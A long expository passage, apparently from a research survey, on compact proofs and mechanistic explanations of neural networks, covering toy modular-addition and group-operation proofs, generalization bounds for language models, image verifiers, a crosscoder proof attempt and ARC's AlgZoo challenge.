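To score a candidate answer at angle γ, the output layer multiplies each neuron's ReLU output by cos(2θ − γ) and adds up the products. If many neurons cover the circle evenly, then apart from the factor that depends on α − β, the sum approximates

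∫ ReLU(cos(s − θ)) · cos(2θ − γ) dθ = ⅔ cos(2s − γ) = ⅔ cos(α + β − γ),

with the integral taken once around the circle. The score is highest when γ = α + β, which is the right answer. The symmetry of the circle does most of the work here, because shifting every angle by the same amount leaves the integral unchanged. Gross explained to Filan that once a proof has used this symmetry, it mainly has to establish that the remaining constant, ⅔ in this version, is positive.

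This greatly reduces the computation needed for the proof. Checking every input separately takes roughly as many steps as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of inputs. Gross says the integration argument reduces this, for this part of the network, to roughly the number of parameters plus the number of inputs. With 10,000 of each, that would be 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. The number of steps can hardly go lower, since any proof requires reading the weights.

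The bounds, however, are "kind of bad", in Gross's words. A real network has a limited number of unevenly spaced neurons, so some boxes overestimate the area and others underestimate it. The researchers know where the boxes are, but not why the errors cancel as well as they do, and a proof can't rely on cancellation that nobody has explained. The Max-of-K proofs have the same weakness, but here the cancellation may reflect structure that someone could still discover.

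*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a wider family of tasks. In mathematics, a group is a set of actions that one can combine or undo, such as the ways of rearranging a row of objects. The networks must output the single action that has the same effect as two given actions in succession. Addition on a clock face is a special case, and Gross says the symmetry Yip found there inspired the work on groups.

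Wu and colleagues start from an idealized network whose weights follow the symmetry of the group exactly. A short mathematical argument shows that this network always gives the right answer, and a calculation that takes very little compute gives the margin by which the right answer leads. The proof then bounds how far the trained network departs from the ideal. If the departure is smaller than the margin, the trained network must be right too. Gross says this second step takes about as much compute as several runs of the network and accounts for essentially all of the proof.

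Compact proofs can also help choose between rival explanations of the same network. Gross told Filan that one can try completely different explanations with the same amount of detail and see which does better. This test is stricter than asking whether an explanation seems plausible, because a proof must also cover whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross compares the task to explaining how a person grows, where one would have to describe the growth processes and also rule out every poison that could stop them.

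### Can the method grow beyond toy tasks?

Filan, who had managed Wu's research, remembered much of the project on group multiplication as tedious work on error terms. He also asked what anyone learns from more proofs about toy models, since nobody worries about networks that multiply group elements.

Gross answered that some of the work carries over. He had thought the methods for bounding errors might be specific to Max-of-K, but they were exactly the same in the two later projects. Whenever he got stuck while shortening a proof, he discovered something about the network that he hadn't understood. This suggests that some of the obstacles are gaps in understanding that further research could close. Other obstacles may remain, because some noise is suspected to have no short explanation. We can't tell from three toy tasks which kind of obstacle will dominate in larger networks.

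Filan also objected that group operations are unusually favorable, since group theory is the mathematical study of symmetry and language is not obviously symmetrical. Gross has a broader idea of symmetry in mind, in which a network treats inputs such as synonyms, or two capitalizations of the same word, alike because their differences don't matter. He argues that a network can only generalize to new inputs if it treats them like familiar ones. This argument is a good reason to expect some compression in language models, but it gives no estimate of how much. Gross expects that merging near-identical inputs would leave a bound intact, while most existing explanations more complicated than that would "completely destroy the bound".

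He says he has met no fundamental obstacle, but he doesn't expect useful compact proofs about language models as companies now deploy them. He thinks proofs have a chance where the stakes are high enough for a developer to change the model to suit the proof. The developer might retrain it, or have an AI system write a simpler program that follows the same principles. For most purposes he would rather prove things about the code an AI writes than about the AI itself.

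An extension that Gross was advising in early 2025 shows how far the method was from ordinary language models. It uses a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of all layers at once through a shared set of features. A proof would start from the performance implied by the crosscoder's description, then bound how far the real network can depart from it. To avoid repeating this for every input, the prover checks how much each pair of features interferes. This takes roughly the computation of running the model once, multiplied by the square of the number of features.

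Gross told Filan that the resulting bounds would almost certainly be vacuous and that the method might save nothing over brute force. The project, then four weeks old, aimed more modestly to find out what the crosscoder's description leaves out. It would do this by measuring only the interference between features and setting aside the general growth of worst-case errors. This could improve interpretability even if it never led to a proof.

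The completed proofs also cover only tasks (Max-of-K, modular addition and group operations) where researchers can list every input and calculate the right answer from a rule. Gross's reasons for optimism don't address this advantage. Gross and colleagues can bound a network's accuracy when some sequences are more common than others by giving each group of sequences a different weight, but only because their groups cover every valid sequence.

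For a model trained on natural data, someone must first decide what to prove and about which inputs. Filan doubted there was an obvious choice for large models. Gross suggested starting with how well the model predicts text, or with a claim that a second model finds nothing dangerous in its outputs for any input up to a certain length. The first can be computed exactly on a fixed set of texts, but Filan said it wouldn't reassure him about a rare catastrophe on future inputs. The second covers far more inputs, but it relies on another neural network's judgment instead of an exact rule for the right answer. Gross acknowledged this would be only a weak stand-in for safety. He hopes that a sufficiently compact proof of even a weak claim would reveal enough about the model to be useful.

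## Proving a useful bound for a model trained on natural data

A proof about a model trained on real text or images would be much stronger evidence than another proof about a toy task. To be useful, it should guarantee better performance than a trivial baseline, rest on an explanation of how the model works, and take less computation to check than running the model on every input it covers. Several existing guarantees for natural-data models meet some of these conditions, but none appears to meet all three for a complete text model.

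How much a bound shows depends on the baseline it is compared with. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Spreading the probability evenly over 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, and researchers usually call a bound non-vacuous if it is below that figure. But predicting each token with its overall frequency gives a much lower loss, even though it ignores context. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common token is a tenth as common as the first, that loss is about 11 bits. A bound above that doesn't show that the model uses context.

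### Choosing the inputs a guarantee covers

Natural text has no exact input distribution, so researchers have to substitute something they can define.

The simplest substitute is a finite corpus, a fixed collection of documents. Running the model on every document proves the exact average loss on the corpus, so another proof is progress only if it takes less computation to check or also covers inputs outside the corpus. Anyone who only wants to estimate the average can run the model on a random sample of the documents. A proof about a corpus also gives no guarantee for text that people write later.

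Researchers could instead invent a distribution with a formula. They would count how often each pair of adjacent words appears in real text, then generate new text from the counts. The probability of every generated sequence is known, but the text makes sense only from one word to the next, so a proof about it would mostly describe how the model behaves on gibberish. Counting triples of words makes the text a little more natural. But a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 125 trillion triples, nearly all of which are missing from any corpus, and a verb may still disagree with a subject five words earlier.

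For one kind of network, word-pair counts lose nothing. If the prediction depends only on the current word, the average loss on real text is

Σ p(a, b) · (−log₂ q(b | a)),

where p(a, b) is the share of word pairs in the text that consist of a followed by b, and q(b | a) is the probability the network gives to b after a. A transformer with no attention layers is such a network. A table of pair counts is therefore enough to prove its exact loss on a corpus of any size, with one calculation for each distinct pair. This proof would technically pass the test, since it uses a fact about the mechanism, namely that the network ignores all earlier words. But it would show very little about networks that do more than look up pairs, so the test should specify a model that uses distant context.

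A template grammar can test whether a model uses distant context, and it still gives an exact list of inputs. One template might produce sentence openings such as "The keys that the teacher lost yesterday", after which the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". With six slots and 100 words for each, the template allows a trillion openings, and a simple rule gives the right verb for every one. Running a model on all of them at 10,000 a second would take about three years. But people rarely write sentences that fit the template, and the model may handle the template's sentences with a shortcut that fails on other text.

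A proof can also cover a neighborhood around each known input. For an image, the neighborhood might include every version in which each pixel's brightness changes by up to 1%. For a sentence of 20 words, allowing four synonyms for each word gives 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. Running the model on every version in a neighborhood is impossible or takes a great deal of compute, so a proof that covers them all is useful. But the proof covers only close variants of inputs already collected. A new photograph of the same road sign differs from the old one in almost every pixel, and would usually fall outside the neighborhood.

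### Statistical guarantees for language models

A generalization bound limits how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. The reasoning is that a model that compresses into few bits, compared with the amount of data it fits, is unlikely to fit that data by luck. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, proved a bound of this kind and evaluated it on the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In slightly simplified form, it is

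new loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + s√C + √(2C) + g.

Here V is the vocabulary size, s measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and g is the loss added by rounding the weights to b bits each. C is approximately (N/D) · b · ln 2, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

For a typical model with one parameter for every 20 training tokens, and weights rounded to three bits, C is about 1/9. The four added terms are then about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, for a total of 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. This is far below the loss from giving every token equal probability, and about half the loss of the Zipf table.

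However, the bound covers only new draws of the next token in contexts from the training text, so it doesn't cover new documents. Lotfi and colleagues had earlier proved bounds that do. But language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and Finzi and colleagues point out that such bounds require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruins its performance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a later bound by Lotfi's team for Meta's LLaMA 2 language model holds for a version with two-bit weights and may not hold for the original. The bound from Finzi and colleagues likewise applies to a rounded and slightly altered model.

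None of these bounds uses an explanation of the mechanism. Two networks with the same size, training loss, variation in loss and rounding error would get the same bound from Finzi and colleagues' formula, even if they computed their answers in different ways.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) is a borderline case. It replaces the activations at one layer of a language model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and derives a bound from the number of features the autoencoder uses. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. For Gemma-2B, which has a larger vocabulary, it is 13.60, compared with 17.97. Both bounds are worse than a Zipf table would achieve with the same vocabulary. About 7 bits of the GPT-2 bound are a penalty for the number of ways to choose the features, even though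 the chosen set contains 24,399 of the 24,576 available.

The features contribute almost nothing to this guarantee, since the bound depends on how many there are, not on what they do. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a standard statistical bound on the unmodified model would be tighter. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average. Applied to their 70,000 test sequences, it would put the true loss at most 0.08 bits above the measured loss, with 95% confidence. They accept the looser bound because they want to relate generalization to the model's internal representations. But a looser bound is weak evidence that the interpretation helped, even if its terms are interpretable.

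### Guarantees for images and their neighborhoods

Verifiers for image networks prove that the classification stays the same for every image within a set distance of a given one. The basic technique replaces each pixel with a range of values and calculates bounds on each later activation. These bounds are loose because the technique ignores how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but treating the two copies separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Better verifiers keep track of some of these relationships and split the problem into cases according to which neurons are active. They make detailed use of the weights, but they apply the same procedure to every network and don't require an explanation of what any part does.

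Randomized smoothing scales to larger networks by ignoring the weights altogether. The user adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading answer has probability p, a theorem guarantees that the answer will stay the same for any change to the image smaller than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, r is about 1.16 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,000 values in a typical photograph, that is less than one of the usual 256 brightness levels per value. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original classifier. Because the user estimates p by sampling, it also has a small chance of being wrong. The theorem would hold equally well for a table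 of memorized answers, so it can't be evidence of understanding.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* comes closer to the natural-data test because it combines a verifier with circuits. Its search starts from the whole network and tries removing one neuron or image filter at a time. The search keeps a removal only if a verifier can prove that the reduced network's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output throughout the neighborhood. To check this, the researchers connect both networks to the same input and bound the difference between their outputs. They compared this method with the usual search, which tests each removal only on sampled inputs.

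| Images | Sampled circuits that stayed within tolerance | Average components (sampled / proved) | Average search time (sampled / proved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 seconds / 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 seconds / 17 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 seconds / 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

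Most circuits found by sampling were wrong somewhere very close to the images used to find them. All the circuits from the provable search stayed within tolerance, and they were only slightly larger, so a few extra components were enough to fix the errors.

The results were similar when the researchers varied the removed components. Circuit researchers usually hold these at zero or at their average value. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found this way stayed within tolerance when the removed components could take any values the neighborhood allows. The provable search again achieved 100%, but took about 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10.

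These proofs cover models trained on natural images, but the explanation doesn't reduce the work of proving a claim. The verifier has to analyze the full network and the reduced copy together, which is more work than analyzing the full network alone. To prove that the network classifies a traffic sign correctly, researchers could apply the verifier directly to the full network, without the circuit. A circuit would save work only if researchers could prove once, over a large region, that it agrees with the full network, and then use the smaller network to prove many other claims.

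### The nearest attempt on a text model

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports on the crosscoder project that Gross had described to Filan. Its main target is TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories on request. The model's training text, simple stories written by larger language models, is easier than most natural language.

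The proof would come with a list of crosscoder features, and their strengths, for every input in a dataset. It would bound, one layer at a time, how far the real activations could be from the crosscoder's description. If layer l can magnify a difference by at most a factor K, then

error after layer l ≤ K · (error after layer l − 1) + t,

where t is the new error from the layer itself, which the prover calculates from the features' separate effects and their interactions.

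This bound is non-vacuous for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. No one seems to have derived a non-vacuous bound from the mechanism of a complete text model yet, although the literature on certifying small networks is scattered and may contain one. Even the outline is incomplete, because it does not account for the sequential structure of text and only partly accounts for attention.

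A successful version might also save little computation. Gross's rough estimate of one model run per pair of features implies about 2.4 million runs for this crosscoder's 1,536 features, while the training set contains about 2.1 million stories. Running the model on a pair of features should take much less computation than running it on a whole story, but the prover must also do some work for each input. The savings would grow with the dataset if the number of features didn't have to grow too, but Gross told Filan that a non-vacuous bound would probably need nearly as many features as data points.

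### Why the errors grow

Depth is a problem because the factor K applies again at every step. TinyStories-Instruct-33M has four attention layers and four MLP layers. If each could triple an error, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to 6.6. With 32 layers of each kind, an error could grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. The actual error usually grows far less, since K describes the most sensitive direction and most errors point in other directions. But the proof can use this only if someone shows which directions the errors point in.

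Language models also represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. The crosscoder fits 1,536 features into 768 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. If the directions were random, two of them would typically overlap by about 0.036, on a scale where identical directions overlap by 1. The other 19 active features would then disturb a reading of the twentieth by about 0.16 if their effects had unrelated signs, but by 0.69 if all the effects had the same sign. This is the same structureless error as in the toy proofs, but each disturbance here comes from a feature that is useful elsewhere, so researchers can't simply delete it.

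In the crosscoder work, changing the explanation to suit the proof reduced this problem. The proof treats the strongest feature at each MLP neuron as the signal and everything else as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for 30% of the total on average. Penalizing the rest during training raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the crosscoder's description, and to 80% with a 20% increase in the description's error. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of what the full description achieved, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

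This is the most encouraging result in the paper, and a similar trade-off appeared in Pythia models across three orders of magnitude in size. But the incompleteness of the crosscoder description is also an obstacle. On average, the full description recovers more than 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last layer's. Even a perfect method of bounding worst-case errors couldn't produce a tight bound from such an incomplete description.

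Attention adds another difficulty because it uses an exponential function, softmax, to convert scores into weights. Suppose a head gives one word 90% of its attention and another word 10%. If each score could be off by 1 in either direction, the odds between the words could change by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the first word's share could fall to 55%. The crosscoder researchers split each score into a part that depends only on position and parts that depend on the active features. They found that few pairs of features affect the score strongly, so this step might require little computation. They have not yet worked out how to handle the information that the head then copies.

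Normalization layers, which the toy Max-of-K network lacked, divide the activations at each position by their spread. If the spread is 2 but the proof can't rule out 0.1, the proof must allow for an error 20 times too large. The crosscoder researchers haven't analyzed these layers in detail. They suggest using networks without them, and cite Stefan Heimersheim (2024), who removed the layers from GPT-2 through further training.

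In image models, too, knowing what a component does is not enough for a proof. ARC gives the example of a neuron that detects curves by combining the outputs of curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between them make the mechanism fairly clear. But proving that the later neuron will respond to a curve would also require showing that no other neuron cancels the signal.

A weaker kind of proof might avoid some of this work. Filan suggested checking a random sample of entries in a large matrix product and inferring that the rest are probably small too. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to work on it, but hadn't figured out how to combine such checks across paths through a network. A guarantee with a one-in-a-billion chance of error would be nearly as useful as a strict proof, provided the randomness came from the checking and not from an assumption about the weights.

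### What should count as a pass

A fair test would use a model trained on human writing, a template grammar that defines an exact list of inputs, and a claim that the model can satisfy only by using distant context. The numbers below are one reasonable choice.

| Choice | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Target model | The 70-million-parameter Pythia model, or a retrained copy whose loss on ordinary text is at most 2% higher |
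| Inputs | A trillion sentences from a template with six slots |
| Quantity | The share of sentences for which the model prefers the right verb form |
| Baselines | 50%, the result of guessing, and the best bound from a general-purpose verifier with the same compute |
| Pass threshold | A proven bound at least halfway from 50% to the accuracy measured by sampling |
| Compute budget | At most a million runs of the model to check the proof, with the cost of finding it reported separately |
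| Test cases | An outsider picks the words for each slot once the method is final |
| Deadline | The end of 2028 |

Comparing against the general-purpose verifier tests whether the explanation matters. If the verifier achieved the same bound without an explanation, the result would be a success for verification but would provide little evidence about interpretability. Allowing a retrained copy lets researchers try Gross's proposed remedies, and the limit on the copy's loss prevents them from replacing the model with a much simpler one.

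Sampling would still estimate the average accuracy with far less work. A stronger pass would therefore include a claim that sampling can't establish, such as that the model never prefers the wrong verb in some large family of the sentences. If a million random sentences produced no mistakes, one could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about three in a million. But a family of a trillion sentences could still contain up to about three million mistakes, which a proof would rule out.

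A pass would show that researchers can control errors through several layers of a network that nobody designed to be easy to analyze. Suppose someone gives strict proofs about large models a 2% chance of ever working, and thinks a pass is ten times as likely if they will work than if they won't. After a pass, that person should raise the estimate to about 17%. The update should be smaller if the proof relies on a peculiarity of the template, such as a single attention head that always finds the subject. A second template from a different outsider would help detect such reliance.

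Failure would be most informative if several teams had worked for years, free to retrain the model, and every bound was still vacuous. To find out why, they could give the same explanation to a mechanistic estimator. If its estimate matched the sampled accuracy, the explanation would be good and the bounds would be failing because of the worst-case treatment of errors, which would count heavily against strict proof but not against ARC's program. If the estimate was also badly wrong, the researchers probably hadn't understood the model well enough, which would count against both approaches.

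## Explaining every weight of a very small network

Proofs about text models are difficult because the models have many layers and overlapping features, and their inputs have no exact distribution. ARC's Jacob Hilton announced AlgZoo in January 2026. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each of which performs a simple algorithmic task. AlgZoo avoids most of the difficulties of text models but sets a higher standard, since an explanation has to account for everything the network learned in training.

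ARC argues that researchers with ambitious goals have worked too much on partly understanding enormously complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. It expects that fully understanding a model with a few hundred parameters will have to become "pretty easy" before anyone can do the same for a language model with billions.

ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks, which read a sequence of numbers one at a time and reuse the same weights at every step. These networks output the position of the second-largest number in the sequence. ARC works through three of them, with 10, 32 and 432 parameters, which read two, three and ten numbers respectively, all drawn independently from a bell curve.

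### Two ways to score an explanation

ARC treats explaining a trained network as making a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. Some estimates are nearly worthless. For example, if a network chooses among ten positions, someone who has never looked at its weights can still estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

One is squared error for a given amount of computation, compared with sampling. If a network's true accuracy is p, running it on n random inputs gives an estimate with a typical error of

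√( p(1 − p) / n ).

The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, and one run takes about 2,600 multiplications. Estimating its accuracy from 10,000 sampled runs takes 26 million multiplications and gives a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation must be at least that accurate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) states the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that some method can always do this if it is given advice such as the network's training history.

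ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, counts surprise in bits. A result with a one in 2ᵏ chance of happening carries k bits. The total for an explanation is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once someone knows it.

A hypothetical machine has ten switches and a lamp that lights in all 1,024 settings. If each setting had an even chance of lighting the lamp, that result would carry 1,024 bits of surprise. Someone then opens the machine and finds two wires running from the same switch. One carries current when the switch is up and the other when it is down, and the lamp needs current from only one of them. If the maker had assembled the parts at random, the wires would share a switch one time in ten and respond to opposite positions half the time, and half of all lamps would need only one wire. The probability of all three coincidences is 1 in 40, or 5.3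 bits. Together they fully explain why the lamp always lights, so the total surprise falls from 1,024 bits to 5.3.

A partial explanation does much worse. The observation that the lamp needs just one wire takes 1 bit to state. But someone who noticed only this would expect the lamp to light in three-quarters of the settings, which leaves 425 bits of surprise.

ARC defines full understanding as a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. If a maker assembled machines at random, one in 40 would have a lamp that always lit. Selecting such a machine takes 5.3 bits of optimization, which equals the total surprise of the explanation above, so that explanation meets the standard.

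Nobody can count the bits of optimization in a trained network so directly. ARC notes that there cannot be more of them than the bits used to store the weights, which is 13,824 bits for 432 weights at 32 bits each. An explanation with more surprise than that certainly falls short of full understanding. Confirming full understanding below that limit is harder, because someone has to judge how much of the weights' precision training needed.

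### Ten parameters

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network's mistakes all fall in two slivers beside the line where the numbers are equal, and its weights show why. ARC first rescales the hidden units, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Suppose the network reads a positive number x and then y. Its two hidden units now hold

max(y − kx, 0) and max(mx − y, 0),

where k is at most 1 and m is at least 1. In ARC's handmade version, both are exactly 1. To decide between the positions, the output layer in effect multiplies the second unit by some positive number Q and subtracts P times the first unit. The result is the second position's lead over the first.

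| Value of y | Active units | Lead of the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Above mx | First only | −P(y − kx) |
| Between kx and mx | Both | (Pk + Qm)x − (P + Q)y |
| Below kx | Second only | Q(mx − y) |

When y is above mx, it is the larger number, and the lead is always negative, so the network correctly picks the first position. When y is below kx, the lead is always positive, which is also correct. In the wedge between these two lines, which contains the line y = x, the two units have opposite effects on the lead, and the network is right everywhere only if Pk + Qm equals P + Q. A negative x produces three more wedges of the same kind, determined by the other two recurrent weights (those that carry information from one step to the next).

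In both of the wedges that matter, training balanced the two sides to about 1 part in 2¹¹, which explains the error rate of 1 in 13,000. ARC counts the surprise in this explanation as follows.

| Observation | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four wedges with one active unit | 4 |
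| The match between coefficients in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Surprise remaining | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

Four of these bits look redundant because, in a wedge with one active unit, the ratio of the two coefficients is the size of one recurrent weight, which ARC has already compared with 1. In the wedge above mx, for example, the ratio is k. Without these four bits, the total would be about 36. The difference hardly matters here, but the total depends on how carefully someone looks for overlaps.

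ARC considers it plausible that about 40 bits of optimization went into selecting the network, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC is therefore "relatively comfortable" claiming that it fully understands the network. This judgment is reasonable, but the 40 bits were not measured, and the upper limit of 320 bits for ten weights is much too high to settle the matter.

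ARC also describes its analysis as fairly brute force. In a much deeper network, checking the regions one by one would take more bits than the weights contain and more computation than sampling, so the method would fail both of ARC's tests.

### Thirty-two parameters

The next network takes three numbers as input, has four hidden units and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC already considers it too deep for a purely brute-force explanation, so the analysis uses approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

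The handmade ten-parameter network shows how a symmetry helps. If both inputs change sign, its hidden units swap values and its scores change sign. Its behavior in each wedge is therefore reversed in the opposite wedge, so three checks are enough instead of six. A trained network obeys such a symmetry only roughly. Using the symmetry still saves checks, but noticing it adds to the total surprise, and the researcher has to estimate the error from treating it as exact.

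ARC published two sets of notes on this network, *Symmetric RNNs* by George Robinson and *Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models* by Hilton. Hilton's notes give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and amounts of computation. The method roughly matches sampling when tested on copies of the network with noise in their weights. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller network.

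So the large advantage over sampling that ARC had on the ten-parameter network was largely gone by 32 parameters.

### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

The third network takes ten numbers as input and has 16 hidden neurons. ARC looked for groups of neurons that receive little from the rest of the network and found one group that computes maxima.

Neurons 2 and 4 track the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' previous values. Neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose the sequence begins 3, 5, 4. After the 3, the neurons hold 0 and 3. After the 5, they hold 3 and 2, which add up to 5. After the 4, they hold 5 and 0. Their sum is always the running maximum, or zero if no positive number has arrived yet.

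Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number, which is 5 − 4 = 1 in the example. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second most recent number out of the maximum. In the example, that number is the 5, so the maximum of the others is 4 and neuron 6 holds 4 − 4 = 0. Neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent number instead.

These leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. With 3, 5, 4, leaving out the 3 or the 4 gives 5, and leaving out the 5 gives 4. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that forms all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time.

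This does not explain the trained network. ARC's account relies on five neurons having few strong connections, but most of the other 11 have many. The handmade network shows only that leave-one-out maxima are one good way to solve the task, and ARC has found no counterpart in it for most of the trained neurons. The formulas for the neurons ARC does understand are approximate. Their errors grow for the more complex neurons, and ARC has not worked out the effect of these errors.

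ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Using the handmade network's 99% as an estimate would be wrong by 3.7 percentage points, about the typical error from running the trained network on 33 random inputs. ARC expects a good estimate to require combining this kind of feature analysis with the symmetry-based checking from the smaller networks, mostly by algorithm rather than by hand.

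### The open challenge

ARC has a standing challenge to design a method that mechanistically estimates this network's accuracy, with a mean squared error as low as random sampling achieves using the same amount of computation. The error is averaged either over copies of the network with enough noise to change the accuracy significantly, or over networks trained from different random seeds. ARC supplies five more networks with the same architecture and says a good method should work on them too. It would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

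The noisy copies prevent an argument from passing merely because it produces one correct number. Anyone can now start from 95.3% and construct an argument that leads to it. But suppose the copies have an average accuracy of 80%, with a typical spread of 10 points. The best single answer for all the copies would then typically be off by 10 points, which is no better than estimating each copy's accuracy from about 15 random inputs.

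The noisy copies also help detect one form of disguised sampling. A researcher could run the original network on a billion inputs in advance, then build the measured accuracy into an "explanation" that seems to take little computation. Each noisy copy has a different accuracy, so the researcher would have to sample again for each copy and count that computation.

However, a method that samples every copy afresh is the same as the baseline, so it would tie. Only the loosely defined word "mechanistically" rules this out. Carefully chosen inputs are another loophole. The network has no bias terms (constants added at each step), so multiplying all ten numbers by the same positive factor never changes its answer. A method could therefore spread inputs evenly over the possible directions and might beat random sampling without revealing anything about the mechanism. A strict judge could give the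 method the weights but forbid it to run the network on individual inputs.

A pass on noisy copies would also be weaker evidence than a pass on networks trained from new seeds. The copies inherit the original's mechanism, so months of manual work on neurons 2 and 4 would still apply to all of them. A network trained from another seed may arrange its neurons differently. A method that handled the five additional networks with no further human work would provide much better evidence for ARC's plan to find explanations automatically.

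### Attempts since January 2026

Nobody appears to have published an independently checked solution as of October 2026. A few readers have posted attempts in comments.

One commenter under ARC's announcement studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The signals these neurons receive from the previous step closely follow a formula that combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the signals, though closer to 95% in some subsets. The commenter called this explanation far from complete. It did not cover most of the other neurons or show how the network stores the position of the second-largest number, and only part of the formula came from the weights.

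Martin Keane tried to describe the whole network. By his account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads, and its angle indicates a position. A correction about a quarter as large indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. When Keane set all inputs except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%.

So the network's errors depend on the eight smaller numbers. An explanation of only how it handles the top two would predict perfect accuracy, which is 4.7 points too high. That is about the typical error of an estimate from 20 random runs. To estimate the accuracy more closely, Keane would have to work out how the smaller numbers interfere, which his description mostly leaves out.

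Another commenter asked Keane to turn his argument into a mechanistic estimate, and pointed out that he would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane worked out which neurons are active for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. Once that pattern is fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear and much easier to analyze. His comment describes these calculations but gives no estimate of accuracy, and he wasn't sure he had done what the commenter asked.

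The boldest claim comes from an AI-written summary under *Returning to ARC*, and its figure agrees with sampling to six decimals. The summary also gives an error rate of 1 in 12,915 for the ten-parameter network. That is plausible, since ARC's own approximation gives 1 in 12,868 and a more exact calculation would take little work. For the 432-parameter network, the summary attributes every error to two numbers of neighboring rank that are too close to separate. It cites as proof that the errors, sorted by rank, add up to the total, but errors sorted into categories that cover every case will always add up to the total, whatever the mechanism. The claim should count for very little until its author releases the code and someone tests the method on noisy copies.

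In August 2026, Christiano replied under the same post that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks". This sounds more pessimistic than ARC's January claims about the 10- and 32-parameter networks, but he may have been applying a stricter standard. He was describing ARC's search for methods that scale to frontier models, whereas people did the January analyses largely by hand.

### Whether tiny networks are a fair test

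*The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM*, an essay defending research on toy problems, acknowledges the objection that some phenomena appear only in large models. A related worry is that tiny networks may be unusually tangled. A network with 16 neurons has so few that training may force each one to do several jobs. A larger network might give each job its own neurons and be easier to explain per weight.

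The evidence from the 432-parameter network fits this worry. ARC's handmade solution needs 22 neurons, six more than the trained network has, so the trained network can't be using that solution in full. Keane found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, which suggests the network has little spare capacity.

ARC's reply, that language models can easily do the same tasks, doesn't quite answer this worry, because a language model might find the second-largest of ten numbers by a method that is easier to explain.

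But ARC has a better answer, because its conjectures apply to tangled networks as well as tidy ones. Even if the network is unusually cramped, a failure of ARC's methods to explain 432 weights that training found easily would be evidence against its hope that explaining a network is not much harder than training it. The failure would be weaker evidence against the hope of researchers who want to explain only the tidier parts of large models.

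To test how much the cramping matters, researchers could train networks with 16, 64 and 256 hidden neurons on the same ten-number task and try to estimate the accuracy of each. If the larger networks were easier to explain, failure on the 16-neuron network would be weaker evidence about language models.

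## Explaining one capability of a small language model completely

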